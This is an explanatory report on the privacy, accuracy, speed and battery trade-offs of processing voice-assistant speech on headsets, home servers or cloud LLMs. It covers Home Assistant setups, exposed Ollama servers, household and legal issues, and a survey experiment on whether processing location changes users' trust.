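1. The satellite listens for the wake word. The project's own satellite, the Voice Preview Edition, does this itself. Very cheap ones such as the M5 ATOM Echo can leave it to the server, according to Home Assistant's *On device wake word on ESP32-S3 is here* (2024).
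2. After the wake word, the satellite sends the recording to the server, which transcribes it.
3. Home Assistant's built-in agent, which doesn't use an LLM, compares the transcript with the commands it knows and the names of the household's devices. If it finds a match, it carries out the command.
4. If it finds no match, the server can pass the transcript to an LLM. Ollama, a program for running language models on your own hardware, can run the LLM on another computer in the house.
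5. A program called Piper turns the answer into sound, which the satellite downloads and plays.

Home Assistant's *Set up a fully local voice assistant* offers two recognisers for the second step. Speech-to-Phrase runs quickly on a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi 4, but it recognises only a limited set of commands. This limit probably helps privacy, because if a satellite wakes by mistake during a family argument, Speech-to-Phrase can't transcribe the argument. It also can't transcribe a request such as "remind me to ring the clinic about my test results", which needs Whisper. Whisper tries to transcribe everything and requires a faster computer.

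Nabu Casa, which sells the satellite, recommends a server with at least an Intel N100, a low-cost processor, for fully local speech processing. Its *Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition datasheet* directs owners of weaker computers to the company's paid cloud. A local LLM needs a more powerful computer. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) reports that recent local models using at least 8 GB of graphics memory did nearly as well as the big cloud models in the project's home-control tests. Small models still make more mistakes, and Home Assistant's *Ollama* page advises people who experiment with local LLMs to give them access to fewer than 25 devices and sensors.

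Even a fully local system makes some internet connections. The server downloads updates and language models, and by default it gets weather forecasts from Met.no, the Norwegian weather service. The server fetches forecasts on its own schedule, so Met.no learns roughly where the house is but not whether anybody asked about the weather. This avoids the leak in Aalto University's example, where a phone had to fetch the forecast to answer the question. Other devices in the house may have their own cloud connections, so a spoken command to a light could still reach the light's manufacturer.

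Home Assistant's paid cloud service, formerly Home Assistant Cloud and now Home Assistant Link, can also do the speech recognition and synthesis (Home Assistant, *Voice Chapter 11*, 2025). A household that chooses this option still has a server at home, but its voice recordings leave the house.

### One setting that sends the transcripts out

The owner chooses which "conversation agent" interprets the transcripts, and the options include local and cloud models. Choosing Anthropic's Claude, for example, splits the processing of a previously fully local system. The audio stays at home, but Anthropic receives the text of every request that Claude handles.

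By default, Claude handles only requests that the built-in agent can't. In the project's example, the built-in agent can process "Turn on the kitchen light", while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" may go to the LLM. Most routine commands therefore stay at home. The requests sent out are free-form, which makes them more likely to be personal.

The owner can also turn off the preference for local handling. Home Assistant's *Create a personality with AI* recommends this for people who want the assistant always to stay in character, for instance as Santa Claus. Almost everything said to the assistant then goes to the LLM, except sentences for which the owner has written a custom response. The guide describes this as a choice between speed and personality, but doesn't mention that it also affects privacy if the model runs in the cloud.

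| Setup | Who receives the recording | Who receives the words |
|---|---|---|
| Local speech recognition, built-in agent only | Home server | Home server |
| Local speech recognition, local LLM | Home server | Home server and the computer that runs the LLM |
| Local speech recognition, cloud LLM, local handling preferred | Home server | Home server; the LLM company receives what the built-in agent can't handle |
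| Local speech recognition, cloud LLM, local handling off | Home server | Home server; the LLM company receives almost everything |
| Home Assistant Link for speech | Nabu Casa's cloud | Nabu Casa's cloud and the home server, plus the LLM company if the owner has chosen a cloud LLM |

Some commands that the built-in agent handles can still reach the LLM company, because Home Assistant can share recent commands with the LLM. This lets someone who has just said "Add milk to my shopping list" follow up with "Add rice". If the LLM is allowed to control the house, it also needs a list of the devices, and a name such as "Grandma's oxygen alarm" can itself reveal something about the household.

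Home Assistant's *Anthropic* page says that Anthropic's commercial terms apply even to hobbyists, and that an optional web search can include the home's location. It doesn't explain which text leaves the house or how long Anthropic keeps it. Anthropic lets developers choose the region where its models run, which would be useful to people who care which country's courts can reach their transcripts. Home Assistant doesn't support this choice because "it is not clear why you would need this in Home Assistant".

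Paulus Schoutsen, the project's founder, argues in *AI is optional, privacy isn't* that local control protects privacy best, but that people own their data and may share it with whomever they like. All the AI features are opt-in. This position is defensible, though it relies on the owner understanding what the opt-in setting does.

Not every owner does. In *Privacy concerns using an LLM with Assist?*, a thread on the project's forum, a user who had switched off several Alexa speakers asked whether adding Claude put them "right back in the open". One person replied that it was basically the same. In another reply, the writer assumed that free services would train on everything, unlike paid ones with a contract against it, and estimated the cost of going fully local at $500 to $1,500. "Basically the same" seems too strong, since Amazon received the user's voice and Anthropic receives only some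 of the words, although the difference is small for the clinic reminder.

### The same arrangement with a headset

In *CyberSelf*, the virtual-reality system for emotional support, the desktop computer acts as the home server and the headset as the satellite. The wearer starts speech recognition with a green button rather than a wake word and stops it with a red one, which should prevent most accidental recordings.

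To keep the whole conversation on the user's own devices, someone would have to replace the cloud LLM with one on the desktop. No outside party would then receive the words, but everything sensitive about the wearer would be on one computer.

The link between the machines needs protection as well. The example address on Home Assistant's Ollama page begins with "http", not "https", so a server set up that way receives transcripts unencrypted. Wi-Fi encryption should stop neighbours from reading them, but someone who compromised the router could.

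### What the owner takes over from the provider

When speech goes to a server the user runs, the provider's reviewers can't listen to it, and the provider can't use it to build advertising profiles or add it to training sets. The user also has to do the work that the provider's security team would otherwise do.

The user's most obvious task is installing updates. In May 2026 the security company Cyera reported a flaw in Ollama that could leak users' prompts, chat messages and stored passwords for other services if anyone could reach the server without logging in (Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026)). A fix was available, but it protects only servers whose owners install it.

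Ollama has no password protection of its own, and Home Assistant's settings let the owner leave the key field empty. On a home network, a guest's laptop can therefore use the model too.

Protecting the server is harder when people want to use their assistant away from home. They can connect through a private VPN or the project's paid service without opening the server to everyone. Setting the router to let in all traffic for Ollama is careless, because it exposes the server to the whole internet.

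The owner also has to delete stored data, including any recordings that Home Assistant's debugging feature has saved. The July 2026 version of Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting Assist* advises deleting the folder of recordings after debugging, but gives disk space as the reason. A backup made before the deletion may still contain the recordings, and if it went to an online storage service, a company may hold them.

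### Home servers open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. If Home Assistant runs on a different machine, the owner has to open Ollama to the home network. The router should still block outsiders, but a mistake in its settings could then let them reach Ollama.

In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the Ollama servers open to the internet. Every day for a year, from February 2025, they scanned the internet's IPv4 addresses (the older and more common kind) on Ollama's default port. They asked each server that answered for its version and list of models, but sent no prompts. They found open servers at 152,137 addresses over the year and at 16,059 on the last day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, while a tenth appeared on 90 days or more.

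Most of these servers were probably not in anyone's home. Xu and colleagues sorted the addresses by the names network operators register for them. They found that 9,540, or 6%, looked residential, 3% belonged to telecoms companies, whose customers include homes and offices, and 24% belonged to cloud and hosting companies. But 57% had no registered name, so the true share of homes could be much higher.

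*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 open servers over 293 days. One classification put 56% of them on fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home broadband, and another put 32% on "telecom/residential" networks. Neither figure distinguishes homes from small offices, and between 16% and 19% of servers had no classification at all. Thousands of home and small-office servers were probably open at some point, but nobody knows how many thousands.

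The totals could be too high or too low. Home broadband addresses often change, so one server can be counted several times. But Censys' *Ollama Drama* found that over a quarter of open Ollama servers did not use the default port, and Xu and colleagues' scan would have missed those. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that a single search in April 2026 with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found over 25,000 open servers, about 7,600 of them in the EU.

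These counts are of open language models, not leaked conversations, and few of the servers may have been used for voice. A stranger who finds an open model can use it at the owner's expense or delete it. Ollama has no command for listing other people's requests, so the stranger would need a flaw like the one Cyera found to read them. The stranger also can't unlock the front door just by asking the model, because Home Assistant carries out the model's instructions, and it acts only on requests made through Home Assistant.

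Old software makes such flaws more dangerous. Xu and colleagues chose five known security flaws and tracked the addresses running a version of Ollama older than the fix. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% of these addresses had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Some of the missing addresses may have belonged to home servers that upgraded and then changed address. Even so, the most common version over the whole year dated from 2024. Large providers also have failures, as Amazon's deletion errors showed, but they employ people to install security updates.

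### The administrator and everyone else in the house

The user's own server usually belongs to one person in the household. When a partner, child, lodger or guest uses the assistant, their request goes to a computer that someone else in the household controls.

Home Assistant has a debug page that shows what the assistant heard in each recent request, how it understood the sentence and what it answered. A satellite isn't logged in to anyone's account, so the software can't tell who spoke, according to the current version of Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting Assist*. That gives little protection in a home of two people, because either can work out that a request they didn't make, such as a reminder about a clinic, came from the other.

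The administrator can also turn on audio recording. Ordinary users can control the home but can't change its settings, a restriction that Home Assistant describes as keeping things safe for children and visitors. It also prevents an adult partner who is an ordinary user from turning the recording off.

Cloud assistants have a milder version of this problem. An account holder can often look through the household's requests, but the provider decides what they can see, whereas the administrator of a home server can install any software they like. If someone's controlling partner runs the server, that partner may be a much greater threat than a stranger at Amazon. In a small office, the manager or IT administrator is in the equivalent position.

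A headset in a shared virtual scene has to reconstruct the faces of all the other participants, which is too much work for it when there are many of them. *Privatar* (Tong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) moves part of this work to a nearby PC, but assumes that the user trusts only the headset and that the PC, the router and every other computer on the network might be spying.

The system splits each face's surface image into 16 frequency components, one of which holds about 95% of the signal's energy. The headset processes the most revealing components itself and sends only weaker ones to the PC, after adding noise adjusted to each person's usual expressions. On a Meta Quest Pro, this let the headset handle up to 2.37 times as many people, with about 6% more error in the reconstructed faces and 9% more energy use.

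The faces belong to the other participants, who have no reason to trust a PC in somebody else's house. When people call a home server trusted, they usually mean that its owner trusts it, but a guest whose voice it processes has no reason to.

*Privatar* protects faces, and its method would be hard to apply to speech recognition. A PC can help draw a face without receiving most of the picture, but a PC that produces a transcript has the user's words. To keep a request from the administrator, the headset would have to recognize the speech and process the language itself, or send the request to a system designed to keep even its operator from reading it, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute. For a lodger, the provider's cloud might therefore be more private than the server in the house.

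### What the law protects at home

The GDPR doesn't apply to what an individual does in the course of "a purely personal or household activity". This exemption will normally cover a family that runs a voice assistant for itself, but not a business, even a small one run from home. It never covers the company that provides a cloud LLM. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same words in an earlier law and held that they didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. Someone who wears a headset in public and sends the speech of passers-by to a server at home might lose the exemption for a similar reason.

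The exemption spares the server's owner a lot of paperwork, but it leaves the rest of the household with fewer rights over their data. Under the GDPR, a person can ask Amazon for a copy of their data and demand its deletion, but they generally have no such right against a flatmate whose server is exempt. Other laws may still help. In Germany, for example, secretly recording someone's private conversation can be a crime.

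In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before they search a home or the computers in it. They can instead demand data from a provider under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Since a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of stored email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), large providers have generally insisted on one for the content of messages, though police can get some account records with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain. Police therefore often need a warrant to read a transcript whether it is stored on a server in the user's home or by a provider.

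The practical differences are larger. A court can forbid a provider from telling its customer about a demand for data, whereas officers who take a server from a house normally have to leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt. But a provider has lawyers who may fight the demand before it hands anything over, as Amazon's did in Arkansas. Police may not need a warrant to search a home server if another resident who shares control of it agrees. If a household combines a home server with a cloud LLM, police can seize the server and separately ask the LLM company for the transcripts it received.

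## What does each location cost in accuracy, speed and battery?

A headset or home computer can keep speech away from the provider, but it cannot run models as large as those in a data centre. Amazon cited its cloud's processing power as a reason for removing the option to process speech locally from some Echo speakers. How much a user loses by processing speech locally depends mostly on the request. As of late 2026, small models handle narrow commands and dictation well and answer many everyday questions, but they are much worse at tasks that take several steps.

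### Small language models on headsets

*AIvaluateXR* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 small LLMs on three headsets (Apple's Vision Pro, Meta's Quest 3 and the Magic Leap 2) and a Vivo phone. The models had between 0.5 billion and 7.25 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. A "7B" model has about seven billion. Most of the models stored their parameters at reduced precision, which saves memory but reduces accuracy somewhat.

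The researchers measured speed in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Excluding results from the smallest language model, the Quest 3 averaged 5.2 tokens a second, the Vivo 6.1, the Magic Leap 2 6.7 and the Vision Pro 11.5. Ordinary speech runs at three or four tokens a second, so all four devices could generate an answer at least as fast as a synthetic voice would say it.

The longer wait comes before the answer starts, because the model first has to process its whole prompt. The Quest 3 processed prompts at 10.9 tokens a second. The clinic reminder is only about a dozen tokens, but an assistant's prompt usually also contains its instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. At that speed, a 500-token prompt would take about 46 seconds, although software can process the unchanging parts in advance.

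Khan and colleagues tested accuracy with 57 questions from two visualisation programs. The model had to give the coordinates of a place on a map in one task and respond to requests about 3D models of biological structures in the other. The best local model, a 7B version of Mistral, scored 80.7 on the map task, against 99.7 for GPT-4o in OpenAI's cloud. On the 3D task it scored 51.9 against 96.3, or 14 and 26 correct answers out of 27.

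Nearly half of the gap on the map task came from formatting. A fifth of the score depended on writing the coordinates in the expected form, which the Mistral model often failed to do. Ordinary software could correct many of these errors. The gap on the 3D task is harder to dismiss, though it was measured on few questions. None of the local models was specially trained for either task.

### Cold and warm response times

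An answer starts sooner if the model is already in memory. The *cold* first response time includes loading the model and producing the first token of its answer. The *warm* time is the time from the request to the first token when the model is already loaded.

Khan and colleagues used a Vision Pro to compare models running on the headset, on a MacBook Pro standing in for the user's own server, and in OpenAI's cloud.

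| Where the model ran | Cold first response | Warm first response |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Pro, five models from 0.5B to 7B | 1.1 to 3.9 seconds | 0.03 to 0.27 seconds |
| MacBook Pro, same models on its graphics processor | 1.2 to 2.7 seconds | 0.3 to 0.7 seconds |
| MacBook Pro, same models on its main processor | 0.7 to 3.7 seconds | 0.3 to 2.9 seconds |
| OpenAI's cloud, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 1.0 to 1.1 seconds, with no separate cold and warm figures | |

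By these figures, a model in the headset's memory starts answering several times sooner than one in the cloud, but the gap is probably smaller in real use. The test prompt, "Give me 20 continuous words as text only", was far shorter than a real assistant's, and each time is an average of only three attempts. On the headset, the 7B model started answering in 0.07 seconds, while a 2.6B model took 0.26. Larger models normally take longer, so the software may have reused saved work from earlier runs of the same prompt, which it couldn't do with a new question.

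One flaw favours the cloud instead, because the cloud requests came from a computer and sending them directly from a headset could add a delay. None of the times include speech recognition or synthesis.

From a cold start, a 7B model compressed to about 2 GB took an average of 83 seconds to load and start answering on the Quest 3 headset, but about 2 seconds on the Vision Pro. The paper lists the same figure as the Vision Pro's, 2.22 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.05, for a different model on the MacBook, so one of the two may be a copying error. The Vision Pro is still very likely faster, since a larger version of the same model started there in 3.9 seconds. A Quest could avoid the wait by keeping the model loaded, but the models took up an average of 2.4 GB of its memory, which a game might need.

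### How long the battery lasts

Khan and colleagues ran models continuously for ten minutes and compared the battery level before and after. The Quest 3 lost an average of 9.7% of its charge and the Magic Leap 2 lost 8.5%. The Vision Pro lost 10.1% when the models ran on its graphics processor and 12.6% when they ran on its main processor. At 9.7% every ten minutes, a full Quest 3 battery would last about 103 minutes.

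Few people would talk to an assistant for 103 minutes without a break. Twenty requests an hour, each needing ten seconds of computing, would run the model for 200 seconds and, at the same rate of drain, use about 3% of the battery. The model itself probably uses less, because the measured drain includes everything else the headset was doing.

The Vivo phone lost only 2.5% of its battery in ten minutes and generated text slightly faster than the Quest 3. This is a good reason to run the model on a paired phone, where almost nobody gains new access to the speech.

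In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) measured the energy that language models use on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, excluding the power the phone uses when idle. A summary of up to 100 tokens took about 50 joules with a 0.5B model and over 300 with a 9B model. A large phone battery holds roughly 70,000 joules, enough for about 1,400 summaries with the small model or 230 with the large one.

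Waiting time was a tighter limit than the battery. The 8B and 9B models took more than ten seconds to finish, and Ehsani and colleagues concluded that only models up to about 3B suit live conversation on this phone. They ran the models only on the phone's main processor, so software that also uses the graphics or AI processor might do better. Cheaper phones couldn't run the models reliably.

Some newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which can affect energy use as much as model size does. *MedPsy* (2026) estimates that on a computer with Apple's M5 Pro chip, a 4B model tuned for medicine used about 232 joules per answer to medical questions. The same-sized model it was based on used about 917, apparently because it wrote much more. Longer answers would also drain a phone's battery faster.

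Sending the request to a server usually uses less battery power than processing it on the device. Earlier research that Ehsani and colleagues cite found that, in most cases, a device used less energy fetching text from a remote model than generating it locally.

### Commands

The models that Khan and colleagues tested are now old, and a model for one narrow task can be far smaller. Apple's Voice Control, which works on phones, computers and the Vision Pro, accepts "insert" but rejects "add" in the same command. *VoiceAlign* (Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah, 2026) describes software that intercepts the user's words before they reach Voice Control. An LLM rewrites the command in the required form, and a synthetic voice speaks it to Voice Control. Among 12 people correcting text this way, 14% of commands failed, compared with 27% in an earlier group of 16 who used Voice Control alone.

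That version sent each command to Anthropic's Claude, along with any selected text and the last five commands, and the reply could take two or three seconds. The researchers then trained a model with 270 million parameters to do the same job, using 1,000 synthetic examples. It gave exactly the right output for 91% of test commands, up from 8% before training, and replied within 200 milliseconds on a MacBook Pro.

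The small model may do less well in everyday use than in its tests. The 12 people never tried it, and its test commands came from the same AI-assisted process as its training examples. A local language model also doesn't make the whole system local. The prototype relied on the web browser for speech recognition, and some browsers send the audio to a server.

Other narrow jobs also fit on phones. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) sets limits for turning a spoken request into a calendar entry on one phone, including 1.5 GB of memory and 104 joules of energy. Between 30% and 60% of the configurations for that phone met all the limits. A reminder to ring the clinic is about as difficult, so its privacy needn't depend on a cloud provider.

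### Dictation

Speech recognisers are now small enough to run locally with only a modest loss of accuracy. In *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR*, Banfic, Fan and colleagues (2026) compressed an Nvidia recogniser from 2.47 GB to 0.67 GB. The compressed version transcribes about half a second behind the speaker and got 8.2% of words wrong on average across eight English tests. The most accurate model in their comparison got 5.9% wrong, but it takes up 4.7 GB and did much worse when it had to transcribe speech as it arrived.

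The kind of speech affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. Before compression, Nvidia's recogniser got about 2% of words wrong in clean audiobooks and 12% in meetings. A headset in a noisy room may therefore have a much higher error rate than the average. The compressed version kept up with speech without a graphics processor, but it ran on 32 cores of a server's main processor, so its speed on a headset is still unknown.

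Recognisers in data centres also trade accuracy for speed. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives an error rate of 13.4% for English when the recogniser works 0.4 seconds behind the speaker, and 11.8% when it waits for the whole recording. These rates come from the developer's own test recordings, so they don't show that Microsoft's compressed recogniser is more accurate.

*Oído* (2026) describes speech recognition on a $5 ESP32-S3, the type of chip that can detect the wake word in Home Assistant's satellites. In streaming mode, the final text arrived 4 to 11 seconds after the speaker finished. That is too slow for conversation, but recognizing speech on the chip would let a satellite send the home server text instead of audio.

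### Open questions

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested over 20 local models on about a million single questions. The best one answered 71% successfully, compared with 23% for the best local model of 2023. It did better on everyday chat (89%) than on reasoning problems (65%). For chat, success meant an AI judge rated the answer at least as good as one from a much larger model.

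"Local" here includes powerful home computers. The best model has 120 billion parameters and needs far more memory than a headset has, while a 4B model, closer to what a headset can run, scored about 50%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that local models can handle 89% of the questions, but this assumes that the best of the 20-odd models is chosen for each question. A household would have to install all of them and know which to trust for each question.

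A home computer has no battery, but it still needs time and electricity to answer. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) compares cloud models with very large local ones running on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. The best local model passed 76% of the tests and took 150 seconds per question, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 89% and took 17 seconds. The Mac used nearly four times as much electricity per question as the cloud was estimated to use, partly because a data centre can share its hardware among many users at once.

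### Jobs with several steps

Small models do worst as agents, which use tools repeatedly and read the result of each step before choosing the next. Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026), in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, tested agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. No model with fewer than 5 billion parameters completed more than 6% of the tasks, and those with fewer than 2 billion completed none. A model with 12 billion completed 73%, but its parameters alone need about 6 GB.

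*Beyond Scaling* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that small models are already good enough for most of what a personal agent does, such as scheduling, using apps and writing structured summaries. One of its examples is a 4-billion-parameter model that matches the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at finding information. But DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so matching it doesn't close the gap to today's cloud models. The AppWorld results are also poor for the kind of app work the paper describes.

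Some of the accuracy gap between local and cloud models comes from the software around the model. According to *OpenJarvis* (2026), replacing Claude Opus 4.6 alone with a 9B local model in existing personal assistants lowered accuracy by 25 to 39 percentage points. The researchers then had cloud models adjust the prompts, tools and settings to suit local models. The resulting systems ran entirely on the user's device and came within 3.2 points of the best cloud system on average.

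Han, Saikumar and colleagues (2026) measured both privacy and performance in *AgBench*. They gave agents 60 tasks, from analysing files to repairing software, on a PC with a high-end graphics card and on a compact computer with an AMD chip. The files and tools stayed on the user's computer, and only the language model's location changed. The researchers marked 527 sensitive items in the tasks, such as passwords and private emails, and counted how many appeared in text sent to the cloud model.

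| Arrangement | Tasks completed (PC / compact computer) | Average minutes per task | Sensitive items that reached the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 35 / 31 | 7.0 / 15.2 | 0% / 0% |
| Local model leads and asks a cloud model for help | 44 / 44 | 6.8 / 17.3 | 22% / 13% |
| Cloud model leads and delegates to a local model | 39 / 39 | 15.8 / 34.1 | 71% / 67% |
| Cloud model only | 50 / 47 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 76% / 76% |

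These figures come from running one task at a time, and the times cover only tasks that all four arrangements completed. When the PC ran eight tasks at once, the local model completed only 12 of the 60 tasks, so a busy household could overload its server.

Both mixed arrangements could be called "hybrid", but they differ greatly in privacy. A cloud model that directs a task needs to read the files and results, even if a local model does much of the work. When the local model directs, it can finish some tasks without using the cloud.

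### Why the hardest requests may be the most revealing

Many assistants handle easy requests locally and send difficult ones to the cloud, as Home Assistant does by default. If a household makes 50 requests in a day and 45 of them concern lights, timers and music, the system could keep 90% of requests at home. But the other five might include "compare the letters from my two consultants and tell me whether they disagree", which reveals more about the household than all the timer requests.

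Difficult personal requests are also likely to be sensitive, because they often involve a lot of personal text. Radovič and colleagues point out that small models become less accurate as the amount of text grows. Longer text also takes a headset longer to process. At the Quest 3's average speed, 3,000 tokens of letters would take more than four and a half minutes. This gives users a strong reason to choose the cloud for the requests that contain the most private information.

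There are many exceptions. A hard physics question may reveal nothing personal, and the clinic reminder is sensitive but easy. None of these studies compared whether people's difficult requests are more personal than their easy ones, so the strength of the link is unknown. Still, the share of requests that stay local is a poor measure of privacy. A cloud such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute would avoid the dilemma if its protections hold.

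Radovič and colleagues tested another approach, in which a cloud model receives the request but none of the user's files, and writes a program for the device to run. When the program has to interpret something personal, such as whether an email concerns an appointment, it calls a small local model. With the strongest of the three cloud models tested, this approach completed 61% of the standard AppWorld tasks, compared with 46% for a program with no local model and 81% for a cloud agent that read everything. A local model with 2 billion parameters did about as well as one with 9 billion.

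The cloud still receives the request, and an error message whenever the program fails. The researchers assume that the request contains nothing private, which may be true of "find my next appointment" but not of "find the email with my biopsy result and book a follow-up".

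## Does telling people where speech is processed change their trust?

In the main experiment on this question, which Bozkir and Kasneci published in December 2025, people who read that a headset processed their speech itself were about as worried, and about as willing to use it, as people who read that the speech went to the provider's cloud. A company that accepts a slower or less capable assistant to keep speech on the headset may therefore not gain more trust from its customers in return. However, other studies, including *Privacy across the boundary* (2026), have reached a different result.

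### The experiment

Bozkir and Kasneci recruited 1,103 people in Germany through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept 1,036 after removing suspected bots and unreliable responses. The average age was 31. Nearly all (1,004) had used generative AI, but only 190 had ever owned an XR headset.

Each participant read about only one imagined headset (a *between-subjects* design). The descriptions varied in whether the headset offered mixed or virtual reality, whether its speech system understood specific voice commands or natural conversation through generative AI, and in which of three places speech was processed. This gave 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions, each read by about 86 people, so roughly 345 people read about each location.

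The description was well over 100 words long and came with a picture. In one sentence, participants read that data for the speech interaction was processed locally within their glasses, on their own server, or "on the application cloud of the speech interaction service provider".

They then rated 32 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral. The researchers measured each *construct*, such as trust, by averaging the answers to related statements. Twenty-three of the statements came from UTAUT2, a standard questionnaire about whether consumers would take up a technology. Bozkir and Kasneci used seven of its constructs and left out price, which didn't apply.

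The other nine statements make up the Mixed Reality Concerns questionnaire. In *Assessing User Apprehensions About Mixed Reality Artifacts and Applications*, Katins, Woźniak and colleagues (2024) drafted 120 statements and cut them to nine with the help of experts and a survey of 200 people. Three of the statements concern security and privacy, three trust, and three social implications, such as the worry that a system could influence someone's behaviour in harmful ways.

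For each construct, Bozkir and Kasneci fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the average answer. In simplified form:

score = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × (own server) + *b*<sub>2</sub> × (cloud) + other terms

"Own server" is 1 for people who read that version and 0 for everyone else, and "cloud" is coded the same way. The headset is the baseline, so *b*<sub>2</sub> is the difference between the cloud and the headset. The other terms account for the type of headset, the type of speech system, and personal characteristics such as age, gender, education and daily use of AI. If location has no effect, *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> should differ from zero only by chance.

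| Construct | What the statements cover | Headset | Own server | Provider cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The glasses would be useful and save time | 3.30 | 3.34 | 3.26 |
| Effort expectancy | They would be easy to learn and use | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Social influence | People who matter to me would want me to use them | 2.42 | 2.53 | 2.42 |
| Facilitating conditions | I would have the resources, knowledge and help I need | 3.63 | 3.63 | 3.63 |
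| Hedonic motivation | They would be fun | 4.01 | 4.04 | 4.04 |
| Habit | Using them would become a habit | 2.58 | 2.63 | 2.50 |
| Behavioural intention | I intend to use them | 2.81 | 2.89 | 2.77 |
| Security and privacy | I worry about unauthorised access, exposure and misuse | 3.64 | 3.67 | 3.76 |
| Social implications | I worry about effects on behaviour and relations with others | 3.47 | 3.41 | 3.48 |
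| Trust | I am confident that the system is secure and protects my anonymity | 2.67 | 2.68 | 2.61 |

No difference between locations was statistically significant, meaning that differences this large would turn up more than one time in 20 even if location had no effect. The choice between mixed and virtual reality made no significant difference either, nor did the choice between voice commands and generative AI.

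The cloud scored worst on three measures: security and privacy, trust, and intention to use. But the same people answered all the statements, and someone who worries about security will probably also report less trust, so the three results are closer to one piece of weak evidence than to three separate ones.

Wherever the processing happened, participants in all three groups were on average more concerned about security and privacy than the neutral point, and less trusting. They also expected the headset to be fun and easy to use, so they did not dislike the technology in general.

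### Which people worried more, and about which data

Men were clearly more accepting of the technology than women on all seven UTAUT2 constructs, and less concerned about security, privacy and social implications.

People who had owned a headset gave lower ratings than other participants on six of the seven measures, including ease of use and intention to use. Bozkir and Kasneci suggest that the novelty had worn off, or that owners know more about what the devices can do. Their regression accounts for current use, so the result may partly reflect people who bought a headset and stopped wearing it. Only 96 participants described themselves as current users.

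Heavier daily users of generative AI were more accepting on five constructs and reported more trust. People who had used generative AI were more concerned than people who never had, but only 32 participants had never used it, and Bozkir and Kasneci advise caution about that comparison.

The paper recommends public education and encouraging people to make these tools part of their routines, because it found a link between using AI and accepting it. The data only weakly support this advice. People who already trust AI are likely to use it more, so the trust may have come before the use. More trust also wouldn't make people safer, since the same companies would still receive the same recordings.

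Participants also ranked 12 kinds of data that a headset might collect, with 1 as the most concerning. The wearer's location came first, with an average rank of 4.3, followed by video (4.5), audio (4.9) and images (5.4). Heart rate averaged 7.9 and body temperature came last at 9.1, although Bozkir and Kasneci had expected unusual or medical data to cause the most concern. Brain waves averaged 5.8, and participants disagreed about them more than about any other item.

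Text ranked well below audio, at 7.3. The survey didn't define "text", so participants may have been thinking of typed messages rather than transcripts of their speech. If they did include transcripts, a headset that transcribes speech locally and sends only the words might reassure people more than it should.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* warns against reading a result that isn't significant as evidence of no effect. It recommends looking at the *confidence interval*, the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. A narrow interval around zero would be good evidence that the location of processing hardly affects trust, while a wide one would mean that the experiment was too small to settle the question.

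Bozkir and Kasneci don't give an interval for the effect of location, so the calculation here is not theirs. It uses their published averages and standard deviations, assumes 345 people in each group, and leaves out the adjustments for age, gender and so on. Average concern about security and privacy was 3.64 for the headset and 3.76 for the cloud, a difference of 0.12. The standard deviations were 1.02 and 0.94, which gives:

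standard error = √(1.02² / 345 + 0.94² / 345) ≈ 0.075

95% interval = 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.075 ≈ −0.03 to 0.27

The same method gives −0.17 to 0.05 for trust and −0.19 to 0.11 for intention to use. Negative numbers mean the cloud scored lower than the headset.

A large effect is therefore unlikely. For comparison, Katins and colleagues tested their questionnaire by describing an augmented-reality guide for tourists to about 100 people. Half of the descriptions added a feature that blocked parts of the real world from view, and concern about security and privacy was 0.61 points higher per statement with that feature. The upper end of the interval for the cloud, 0.27, is less than half of that.

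A small effect is still quite possible. A difference of 0.12 would result if 12 people in every 100 moved one step up the scale, and a company with millions of customers might care about that. If the true difference were exactly 0.12, an experiment of this size would find a significant result only a little more than a third of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,050 people for each location, three times as many as Bozkir and Kasneci had.

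Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, also recommends equivalence tests here. Researchers choose a difference they consider too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The headset and the cloud would just pass as equivalent on security and privacy with a limit of a quarter of a point, but would fail with a limit of a fifth. Nobody chose a limit before seeing these results, so neither answer deserves much weight, but they do show that a small change in the limit changes the answer.

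### Did participants take in the location?

The interval is for the effect of reading a sentence about where speech is processed. Knowing where your speech goes could have a larger effect, because some participants may have skimmed, misunderstood or disbelieved the sentence.

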